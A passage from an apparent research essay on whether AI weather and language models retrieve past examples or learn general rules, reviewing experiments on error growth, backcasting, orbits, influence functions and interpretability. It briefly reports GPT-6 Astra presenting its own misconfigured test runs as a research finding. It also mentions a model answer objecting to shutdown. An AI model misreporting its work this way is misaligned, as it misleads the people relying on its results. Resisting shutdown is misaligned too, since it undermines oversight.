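A checker can make an unreliable method powerful. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. A complete attempt has about a 0.004% chance of being correct, so the model would need around 23,000 attempts on average. If the checker instead tests each step as the model writes it, and the model retries only the failed steps, it needs to write about 1,010 steps in total. A model that only guessed plausible steps from similar proofs could then produce a valid proof, but much of the reliability would come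 from the checker.

The October results don't look like blind search. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues estimate at very roughly $100 to $1,000. That is too little for thousands of agents to try everything, but enough for many failed attempts. The result on the zeta function probably took much more. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how often a check changed the model's approach.

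Kambhampati's group would add that a model trained with a checker has already learned the checker's verdicts. But if the model then takes valid steps in unfamiliar problems without outside help, it is doing what a general rule would do. The disguised planning problems test this. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models no tools and used their checking program only to grade finished plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when they were disguised.

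Models do worse where no program can check the result. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing charts. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models met the standard for Epoch's employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, as one would expect if they normally worked by recombination without a checker. But inexperienced human researchers do this too.

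Epoch's earlier round of tests found some weaknesses that retrieval would not predict. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models did relatively badly at picking up patterns from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many charts in Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered one, although a system that works by matching should be good at imitating examples. In another task, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of its test runs gave no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Neither copying nor combining old ideas obviously explains this error of judgment.

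### Models trained on text up to a certain date

The closest counterpart to deleting storms is to train a language model only on text written before a certain date. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have built such models, called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a larger model trained on English text from before 1931.

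Talkie's training text contains no computer programs, so its developers tested whether it could learn to write them from a few examples in its input. It wrote only very simple ones correctly, mostly one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the input included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. It could not have recalled this function from its training text, and copying from the input would have kept the plus sign, so it must have used something more general about how to reverse an operation. But this is one very short program, and many of its other attempts failed.

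A cutoff date removes all later texts regardless of their content, so it avoids the false limit that the cyclone experiment may have created. But a few misdated documents, or old books with modern introductions, can still reveal later discoveries.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding test, which is to train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence against retrieval, but failure would be weak evidence for it. Almost every physicist of the time would also have failed, and little text survives from before 1911 compared with what current models are trained on.

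Mathematics would allow a more graded test. Researchers could choose a technique that mathematicians introduced in a known year and train one model on text from before that year and another on text that includes the technique. Both models would attempt problems that the technique solves, along with equally hard problems that older methods solve. If models only recombine published techniques, the model trained on the earlier text should fail on the problems that need the new technique, however much computation it uses. If it reinvented the technique, recombining published methods would not be enough to explain its success.

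## What error growth, reversed time and recovered laws reveal

Tests that delete storms from the training data or disguise problems check whether a model's predictions are right. Researchers can also examine how the predictions behave. They can start two forecasts from almost the same state and measure how fast they diverge, train a network to predict the past, or check whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law of gravity.

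### How a nudge affects each kind of predictor

The definitions of replay, blending and a transition rule imply different responses to a small change in input. The comparison below is based on those definitions, not on an experiment.

In the barometer example, the pressure was 1010 hPa yesterday and is 1004 today, so day B is the nearest and replay forecasts 998. The forecast would be the same if today's reading were 1004.1, or anything else between 998 and 1015 hPa, because B would still be the nearest day. At 997 hPa, D becomes the nearest day and the forecast jumps to 1001. Two replay forecasts from nearly identical states are therefore usually identical. Making the starting states ten times closer makes a jump between their forecasts about ten times rarer but doesn't reduce its size.

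With blending, halving a small nudge roughly halves the change in the forecast. When the predictor takes its own output as input, each step multiplies a small difference by a factor that doesn't depend on the difference's size, so differences grow or shrink exponentially. Local regression does the same. In the pocket-calculator example, the fitted slope of 2.3 turns a difference of 0.001 into 0.0023, where the true rule gives about 0.002. Even DynaBase, which uses a single analog, multiplies a difference by α at each step as long as both states have the same nearest neighbor.

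Under a good transition rule, two forecasts should diverge as fast as two states of the real system would. In the atmosphere, that speed depends on how far apart the states are.

### The missing butterfly effect

In ordinary chaos, each halving of the starting error adds the same amount of forecast time, so better measurements could in principle extend forecasts without limit. The *butterfly effect*, in the strict sense meteorologists use here, means that smaller errors grow faster. Suppose an error takes a day to double from half the acceptable size, half a day to double from a quarter of it, a quarter of a day from an eighth, and so on. The forecast then fails within 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days, however small the starting error.

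Simulations suggest that the atmosphere has such a limit at about two weeks. Tiny errors first grow in thunderstorms, where they rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves and air flowing out of the storm tops then spread the errors until they alter whole weather systems.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that the AI model Pangu-Weather roughly reproduced the growth of large errors but not the rapid early growth of tiny ones. Their larger study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), tested six AI models alongside ICON, a German physics-based model. They ran each model from five versions of the weather on 26 June 2021 that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in a starting state, then measured how much the winds about nine kilometers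 up varied among its five forecasts.

| | ICON | Pangu-Weather and Aurora | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first 12 hours | Rises about 100,000-fold on the finest grid | Rises slowly or dips slightly | Rises fast |
| Where the differences appear | Mainly where it rains | Where the larger errors of ordinary forecasts grow | Spread evenly, as numerical noise |
| Limit on forecasts as the starting differences shrink | 12–13 days | None | About 15 days |

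FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with ordinary equations for the movement of air, also showed faster early growth on graphics processors, which AI models normally use. This faster growth vanished when Selz and Craig ran the same models on ordinary processors, so it probably came from rounding errors. After about two days, the variance grew at a similar rate in all the models, doubling roughly once a day.

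The steady error growth in Pangu-Weather and Aurora is evidence against replay, because most nudges this small would have left a replayed forecast unchanged. It is compatible with smooth blending, local regression or a transition rule.

Selz and Craig favor a retrieval account. They describe purely data-driven weather models as "a revival of the idea of forecasting by finding close analogs", and suggest that these models find local analogs and generalize from them cleverly. They think a model would need much closer local analogs than the training data contain to learn the butterfly effect. Their experiments don't test this interpretation, and the missing butterfly effect gives it little support. The errors in the training data are about a thousand times larger than the nudges, so no method could learn from that data what such tiny differences do. Systems with known equations can also lack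 the butterfly effect. Lorenz's three equations from 1963 are chaotic, but errors in their solutions grow at a rate that doesn't depend on the errors' size, because the system has no small, fast motions.

The omission barely affects today's forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would become the main source of error only if uncertainty in the starting state fell to about a tenth of its current level. Newer models have made some progress. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that errors in four recent AI models spread correctly from small to large scales, but that the models still reproduce the rapid early growth poorly.

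### Predicting yesterday's weather

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trained one network on ERA5 to predict the next day's weather and another to predict the previous day's. The networks had the same design and training data, with inputs and outputs swapped. They counted a prediction of the 500 hPa height as skillful while its departures from normal correlated above 0.6 with the real ones. Forecasts stayed skillful for 9.1 days, and predictions of the past, or *backcasts*, for 6.5 days.

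Physics-based models can't do this. Friction and mixing smooth out small differences as time passes, so running the equations backward amplifies those differences, and the calculation soon breaks down. Suppose a ripple in temperature loses half its height every hour as heat spreads. A ripple half as wide fades four times as fast, halving every 15 minutes. If a computer runs the equation backward for five hours, an error shaped like the wide ripple grows 32-fold, while one shaped like the narrow ripple grows about a million-fold.

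A network avoids this problem by estimating which earlier state, among those that actually occur in the atmosphere, best fits the present one, rather than running the equations backward. Simple statistics can do something similar. If today is 5°C warmer than normal and temperatures on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear guess for both yesterday and tomorrow is 4°C above normal.

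An analog forecaster can also predict the past, by taking the state that came before the analog instead of the one that came after. The barometer table lists the pressure on the day before each stored day, so a match can supply the pressure for either the previous day or the next. We therefore can't use a network's skill at predicting the past to determine whether it works by retrieval.

The gap between 6.5 and 9.1 days can't distinguish the network from a library of past weather either. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to irreversible processes, and it was widest in the tropics, where the release of heat in clouds is especially strong. But a library would probably show a gap too, because friction and mixing can make different weather states more alike. You can't easily tell from a lukewarm cup of coffee whether it was hot or merely warm an hour ago. Likewise, two weather states that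 match well now may have differed more a day ago than they will a day from now. Running a local analog method forward and backward in time on the same data would show whether its gap resembles the network's.

### What coarse training data leave out

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the skillful backcasts, the missing butterfly effect and the surprising accuracy of AI forecasts all to the coarse-graining of the training data. ERA5 doesn't resolve individual clouds, and a network trained on one state a day also gets no data on what happens in between. Errors grow fastest and friction acts most strongly in these small, fast motions. A network trained without them can still learn their average effect on the larger weather pattern.

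They tested this on a version of Lorenz's 1996 system with 8 slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones. They trained twelve networks with the same architecture to predict either the future or the past, from either the slow variables or all 264, in steps equivalent to about 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. The forecasting networks differed greatly in how fast they amplified a tiny error in the slow variables:

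| What steps the system forward | Time for a tiny error to double |
|---|---|
| The true equations | 3.8 hours |
| Network trained on all variables, 36-minute steps | 3.1 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables only, 36-minute steps | 27 hours |
| Network trained on slow variables only, 6-hour steps | 30 hours |

The network with all the variables and the shortest step behaved most like the real system. Its errors showed butterfly-like growth, and the corresponding backcasts blew up, as they do with the true equations. But its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error of those from the network with the coarsest data.

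All twelve networks trained on squared error, so this alone doesn't remove the butterfly effect. Errors in the reanalysis can't be the whole explanation either, because the effect was also missing when Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on a simplified climate model's output, which contains no observational errors.

Faster error growth may not explain all of the lost accuracy. The complete system also seems to have been harder to learn. After a single 36-minute step, the network trained on all the variables already had about seven times the error of the one trained on only the slow variables, despite having received more information.

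Pangu-Weather allows a similar test with real weather, because its developers trained separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The shorter steps normally only fill in the hours between longer ones, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own. The 24-hour network's forecasts were skillful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. In the 1-hour network, small errors grew quickly, as in the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were skillful for only 2.0 days.

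This comparison is also complicated, because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and each run adds its own error. The network also developed unphysical behavior near the poles and too much variation at the smallest scales, and its early error growth didn't consistently follow the rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect.

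They also ask whether AI weather models learn the dynamics of the atmosphere or only learn how weather unfolds "the way one learns a video". They deny that skillful backcasting supports the second answer, even though a video plays backward as easily as forward. Their reason is that the same architecture acquires a direction of time when its training data are more complete. A model that works in both directions could also have learned a law. Newton's laws, for example, describe a frictionless pendulum equally well forward and backward in time.

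Coarse-graining is also part of their answer to the estimate that analog forecasting would need 10³⁰ years of data. They cite the advantages of fitting a smooth function and learning from other regions, and add that errors grow more slowly in coarse data, so a prediction can start from a less exact fit. These are good reasons not to apply the estimate to AI weather models, but slower error growth would also help an analog forecaster. If errors double eight times more slowly, an equally good match stays useful for eight times as long. Coarse-graining can therefore help explain why forty years of data are enough, but it doesn't show how a network uses them.

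### Disturbances that no weather map has shown

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather on artificial states. They started from the average weather of a whole season, which is smoother than any day in the training data, and added one local disturbance. Left alone, Pangu-Weather would change the average state x̄ into something else, N(x̄), so they subtracted this change at every step:

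next state = N(x) − [N(x̄) − x̄]

Without a disturbance, the weather then stays exactly as it was, so any later change comes from the disturbance. In all four of their experiments, the effects spread outward from the source. They had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe immediately, since nothing in the training prevents that.

In one experiment, they lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 meters over part of the North Pacific and changed nothing else. Real lows of this kind have winds circling them, but this one had none. After one simulated hour, air was moving toward the low at about 5 meters per second. After three hours, it was moving at up to 10 and had begun to turn clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the Northern Hemisphere. After six hours, the wind blew nearly along the contours of the low, and the low had partly filled. When they placed the disturbance on the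 equator, where this effect of rotation vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

A predictor that returned recorded outcomes should have produced circling winds from the start, because those are the winds on record around such a low. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Pangu-Weather has learned something about how pressure sets air in motion, not only which winds usually accompany which pressures. The result is better than one might expect from Platzer and colleagues' work on Lorenz's 1963 system, where states on the attractor gave almost no information about states pushed off it. Real weather is never perfectly balanced, so the training data may have contained enough small imbalances for the model to learn from.

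The other experiments are weaker evidence, because the record contains closer precedents. Steady heating in the tropics produced the expected pattern of waves, and a disturbance on the winter jet stream grew into storms with fronts. A weak low in the tropical Atlantic became a hurricane only if it started more than about 5 hPa below its surroundings, and it decayed when Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapor. They compared these results with theory and earlier studies, not with the same experiments in a physics-based model, so they showed that the responses were plausible but not how accurate they were.

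### Orbits without Newton's law

The planets offer a simpler case, because both the pattern and the law behind it are known. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses around the sun. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

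That accuracy doesn't rule out retrieval. About five numbers determine a planet's motion: the size, shape and orientation of its orbit, its place along the orbit and the mass of its star. The training data contained about 10 billion positions. By the distance law for analogs, the nearest stored case would typically match each of the five numbers to within about (10¹⁰)^(−1/5), or 1%, of its full range. A prediction that accounts for 99.99% of the variation has a typical error of about 1% of the normal spread, so a good lookup method might come close to that accuracy.

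Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer further to predict the force on each planet, but its predictions were poor. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the predicted forces, and it found a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. They conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one universal law.

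An orbit doesn't reveal the planet's own mass, on which the force depends. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true force values for every test system, which is enough to work out the missing factor if one knows the distances. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the formula was wrong. The five different formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because a formula search always returns a formula, and when no simple law fits, small differences in the data can lead to very different ones.

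The experiment is weak evidence that the transformer relies on retrieval rather than rules. To show that the forces were predictable, Vafa and colleagues used a comparison method that retrieved the two most similar stored cases and based its predictions on them. Given the true positions, velocities and masses, this method predicted the forces well. The transformer evidently failed because it did not represent the planets by the right variables when it learned the new task, which could happen whether a system retrieves or uses rules.

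A result with the board game Othello points more clearly to a shortcut. Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The model had kept enough information to predict legal moves but not the full position.

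### Kepler's method or Newton's

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) replies that adapting a model through further training can corrupt the physics it has already learned. If so, a failure after that training wouldn't show what the model knew before. But Vafa and colleagues meant to test how the model learns new tasks, and a model that couldn't use the law of gravity to learn about forces would have only part of what Newton gained from it.

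Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the transformer's design. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so the transformer had to learn which intervals were neighbors. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not compute distances or forces. They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added random noise to the inputs to make the transformers less sensitive to their own errors.

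What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, their internal values encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. With only two, it was the other way round. The reason is visible in the standard formula for stepping a planet forward:

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

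A network given two positions can't fit an ellipse to the whole orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. These tests were simpler than the original, with one planet and the same star every time.

The networks that fitted ellipses made better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Fitting an ellipse is a compact general procedure that works for orbits the network has never seen, so it is neither retrieval nor a collection of shortcuts, although it doesn't involve the cause of the motion. A predictor that fails to recover Newton's law may therefore still have a general rule.

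The finding may also be relevant to AI weather models. These usually receive only one or two past states, so they have little history to fit a curve through, whereas a language model or a time-series model can use thousands of earlier values.

A sudden push to a planet from a passing object could distinguish the two ways of predicting orbits. A network that predicts from the last two positions should follow the new orbit as soon as both come from after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions should make errors for much longer, because most of its input still comes from the old orbit.

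## What training data and internal computation show

A network that fits ellipses and a network that computes forces can both predict orbits well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues could tell them apart only by looking at their internal values. Researchers can inspect a predictor directly by tracing an output back to the training examples that shaped it, or by working out how the network gets from input to output. They have done far more of both with language models than with AI weather models.

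### Influence functions

To measure how much an output owes to one training example, one could delete the example, train the model again and compare. For a large model this would cost far too much. An *influence function* estimates the effect without retraining, by calculating how the output would change if the example counted slightly more in training:

influence of x on f = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's error on example x, and f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer. The gradients ∇L and ∇f give the rate at which each of these changes with each parameter. The *Hessian* H describes how steeply the total training error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Extra weight on x pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L, and H⁻¹ makes them move less in directions where the total training error rises steeply. ∇f then converts the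 movement into a change in the output.

Suppose a model's only parameter is the average of 100 temperature readings, and that average is 20°C. For squared error, a reading's influence on the average is the reading minus the average, so a reading of 30°C has an influence of 10°C. Counting that reading twice raises the average by about 10/100, or 0.1°C.

A large language model's Hessian has far too many entries to compute, but in 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated it well enough to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. Typical outputs were influenced by a great many training passages rather than memorized from a handful. In larger models, the influential passages were more abstractly related to the output. For an answer objecting to being shut down, the most influential passages for a small model mostly shared short phrases with it, such as "continue existing",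 while those for the largest model shared the answer's theme.

One of their results fits retrieval better. When a model completes "The first president of the United States was" with "George Washington", training passages that mention the office before the name strongly influence the completion, but passages that name Washington first have almost no influence. A model that learned the fact in a general form should have been able to learn it from either order.

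### Documents with answers and documents with procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts and how they solve mathematical problems. They asked two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions each. The mathematical questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines through two points, and simple linear equations. For every question, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the model's answer, including any steps it wrote out.

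| | Factual questions | Mathematical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer among the 500 most influential documents, smaller model | For 55% of questions | Found only twice |
| The same, larger model | For 30% of questions | Never |
| Do the same documents influence different questions? | Mostly not | Often, if the questions are of the same type |
| Influence of a single document | Usually larger, but varies widely | Usually smaller and steadier |

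The sample contained answers to the mathematical questions. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, Ruis and colleagues found documents with intermediate steps of the solution, but these documents were not among the most influential. For the slope questions, the influential documents often gave the procedure, as a formula or as a few lines of code that divide y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁. Such documents were in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions with the larger model and for 16 with the smaller one.

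Slope questions also look alike, so similar wording might have produced the overlap in influence. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that resembled the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no such overlap. Some of the overlap among the mathematical questions did seem to come from how the steps were formatted.

The main weakness is that the sample covers only a small part of the training text, so the documents that matter most for a given sum may lie outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also left later fine-tuning out of their calculation and treated the attention layers, where induction heads do their copying, as fixed. A small influence from each document is not enough to show that the model uses a rule, because a predictor that averaged thousands of similar cases would also depend only slightly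 on each one. The content of the influential documents is better evidence.

Other researchers have changed the training data instead of estimating its influence. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training language models first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves their later learning from ordinary language, code or mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of algorithmic data strengthen particular reasoning abilities. These sequences contain no facts about the world or solved exam problems, so the models must have carried over something other than stored answers, presumably general ways of handling symbols.

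### Common and rare items

A model that retrieves should do best on whatever its training text mentions most, and language models show this pattern with facts. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with around ten such documents and over 55% of questions with around 10,000. Nobody can work out from general principles when a particular library opened, so a model that knows the date has to have stored it somehow.

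Arithmetic is a better test because a rule for multiplication works equally well for rare and common numbers. In the same year, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, multiplied common numbers much more accurately than rare ones. Its accuracy was over 20 percentage points higher when one factor was 24 than when it was 23. On some tasks, its accuracy was over 70 points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth.

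In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the same rule solves both. OpenAI's o1 later did far better on tasks of this kind but was still more accurate when the answer was likely.

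These effects rule out a model that only applies an exact rule. They are still compatible with a model that uses rules, because practice can make a rule more reliable, as with base-eight and base-nine addition. A model might also compute an answer by a rule and then weigh it against what usually comes next, which would make it more accurate on familiar sentences but less accurate on unusual ones.

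### Copied phrases

Exact-match tools look for direct copying. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which compares an answer from one of the institute's open language models with all of the several trillion tokens in that model's training data. Within seconds, it highlights long or unusual phrases that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them.

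If a phrase in a model's output also appears in its training data, the model could have copied it, but the match doesn't prove that it did. People write "at the end of the day" without copying it from any particular document. Finding no match proves even less, because a model can retrieve a document's content and reword it. Ruis and colleagues found that the influential documents for a factual question often gave the answer in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a word-for-word search would miss them.

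Counting matches over many texts is more informative with human writing as a baseline. In 2024, William Merrill and colleagues compared the two for a family of open models. Sequences of more than four tokens were less often new in the models' text than in text by people, while shorter sequences were more often new. The models thus reused longer fragments more often than people did, as one would expect from recombination, but the difference was one of degree.

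### How much a model can store

A network can store past examples only in its parameters. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated how much those parameters can hold by training small transformers on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences share no patterns, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. The amount memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, however much data the models received. With real text, the models memorized until they were nearly full. Given still more text, they retained less about each passage and predicted new passages better. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter of facts it can use to answer questions.

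At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, each with about three bits that the model could not have predicted, the data contains about 45 trillion bits, over 1,000 times what the model can store. The model may have memorized passages that recur often, but it can't contain a compressed copy of all its training data. Most of what it stores must be patterns that many passages share, although these could be shortcuts as well as rules.

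The same arithmetic gives an even tighter limit for GraphCast, whose 36.7 million parameters could store about 132 million bits. That is about 2,300 bits for each of the roughly 57,000 states in its training data, enough for some 230 three-digit numbers. A full state consists of about 235 million numbers.

The capacity figure comes from transformers and may not be exact for GraphCast's design, but even if it were ten times too low, GraphCast could not store a library of detailed maps. It might still store coarse summaries, since the constructed analogs for sea surface temperature described each state with only 20 numbers. But a forecast on a grid with points 28 kilometers apart contains detail that such summaries lack, so GraphCast would have to generate most of that detail by some general procedure. Larger models have more capacity. Aurora, with 1.3 billion parameters, has about 35 times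 as much as GraphCast.

### Arithmetic and planning inside language models

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models, including versions of Llama 3, answer short arithmetic problems. They found that individual neurons responded to simple properties of the problem and raised the probability of every answer that fitted. For example, if one neuron supports all numbers from 150 to 180 and another supports all numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 get support from both, and further neurons can determine which of these the model gives. The researchers found no table of memorized answers, nor the column method that children learn at school. When they switched off the neurons for one property, the model did worst on the problems with that property. They called this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics", and it closely matches the patchwork reading.

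Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They built a more interpretable approximation of the network, traced which internal features affected which others, and tested the result by changing those features in the original. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used a kind of lookup table for final digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Combining the two gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

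The digit table is a clear case of retrieval, but it is part of a more general method. It has at most 100 entries, but combined with the size estimate it covers thousands of sums. The model also used the entry for 6 and 9 in text that did not mention addition, for instance to work out the year of a scientific journal from its volume number. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one. It had evidently learned how to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning how to add.

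Lindsey and colleagues also followed the model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model already had features active for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. A model that only continued from the latest words would not need to choose the final word so early.

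When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. After the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. The nearest-neighbor language models were bad at joining two facts in this way. But the researchers got a satisfying account from the tracing method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may not be typical.

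Some networks learn a single compact rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, and showed it only 30% of the possible sums. At first the network memorized those sums and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the rest right. By then it was representing the numbers as angles on a circle and adding the angles with trigonometric identities. The network went from memorized answers to a rule with no change in its data or training method, so knowing those isn't enough to tell how a model works.

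Models trained on board games are an intermediate case. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal values. When they edited those values to describe a different position, the model usually predicted moves that were legal in that position. Such a model keeps track of a state and uses it, as a transition rule requires, although results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that this state may be incomplete.

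### Inside AI weather models

GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe and updates them in 16 successive layers. None of the 512 numbers has an obvious meaning alone. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) interprets them with a *sparse autoencoder*. This second network rewrites the numbers at each point as a combination of 32 *features* from a dictionary of 4,096.

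One feature inside GraphCast was active wherever there was a tropical cyclone, in all the major ocean basins. To test whether the model used this feature, researchers multiplied its strength by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The forecast hurricane became stronger with higher factors and weaker with lower ones. It kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, although the highest factor made it grow without limit.

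At moderate values, the altered winds still balanced the altered pressures around the storm's center. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, FourCastNet's storms lacked this balance near their centers. GraphCast may have learned how pressure and wind are related in a cyclone, or its later layers may correct errors introduced by the edit. In either case, one mechanism affects storms in different oceans, which is consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that training on storms in one ocean helps a model forecast storms in another.

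Another feature followed the extent of Arctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. The feature might instead follow the calendar, because sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons and GraphCast receives the time of year.

A sparse autoencoder can also make a model seem more neatly organized than it is. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five sparse autoencoders on the same GraphCast layer and compared their features with 205 real cyclones. All five had several features that carried information about a cyclone's position and pressure, but the features differed from one autoencoder to the next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best feature's overlap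 with the cyclones ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. "The cyclone feature" is therefore partly a product of the method. A more robust finding is that the best features in GraphCast's early layers matched where a cyclone was, while those in deeper layers matched where it would be six hours later.

Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, turned the unfinished forecasts inside GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather into ordinary weather maps. They stopped each model after every layer, used a simple fitted transformation to convert its internal values into suitable input for the final stage, and ran that stage to produce a map. In all three models, early layers made large, smooth corrections and later ones added finer detail. Wind and pressure were in balance from the start in large patterns but came into balance gradually in smaller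 ones.

This is very different from looking up one past map and reading off the next. But it doesn't show that the models use a physical rule, because large patterns account for most of the variation in weather, and any method that reduces squared error step by step would probably correct those first. Beylich and colleagues, who include Selz and Craig, treat the question as open and say the models might "merely interpolate statistically" among past situations, solve the known equations implicitly, or use some new description of the physics.

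Their most telling result for recombination came from skipping all the layers. Without them, GraphCast's mesh points cannot exchange information, so each part of the map depends only on nearby weather, the location and the time. For most variables, the squared error of a six-hour forecast was still only 30–70% of that of a no-change forecast. The predicted changes in 500 hPa height had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the full forecast. Much of a short forecast can thus be made from local conditions, which is also why van den Dool could make good 12-hour forecasts from local analogs.

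Craig, Selz and colleagues, in *The physics of AI weather models*, looked for signs that different models have learned the same thing. For a given place, they checked whether GraphCast and Aurora treat the same moments in January 2020 as similar. On a measure where 1 means complete agreement, the models scored about 0.8 in the tropics and 0.5 in the wintry middle latitudes. These preliminary results suggest that both models represent much of the same weather as similar. An analog method must also identify similar weather, so the agreement doesn't favor learning a rule over matching the past. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026) presents a program for exploring such internal patterns. In its first examples, combinations of GraphCast's internal values lined up with low-pressure troughs and with humid air, but the paper did not test whether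 the model uses these combinations.

Researchers can also change a model's parameters directly. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026), AI agents under human supervision altered groups of parameters in neural networks that serve as fast substitutes for climate models. In one atmosphere model, halving any of 28 groups changed the model's output for the next six hours in a way distinctive enough to identify the group. Random changes of the same size also left repeatable patterns, so a pattern did not identify a physical process. In year-long runs with smaller changes, four of six altered groups were no longer recognizable after the first month.

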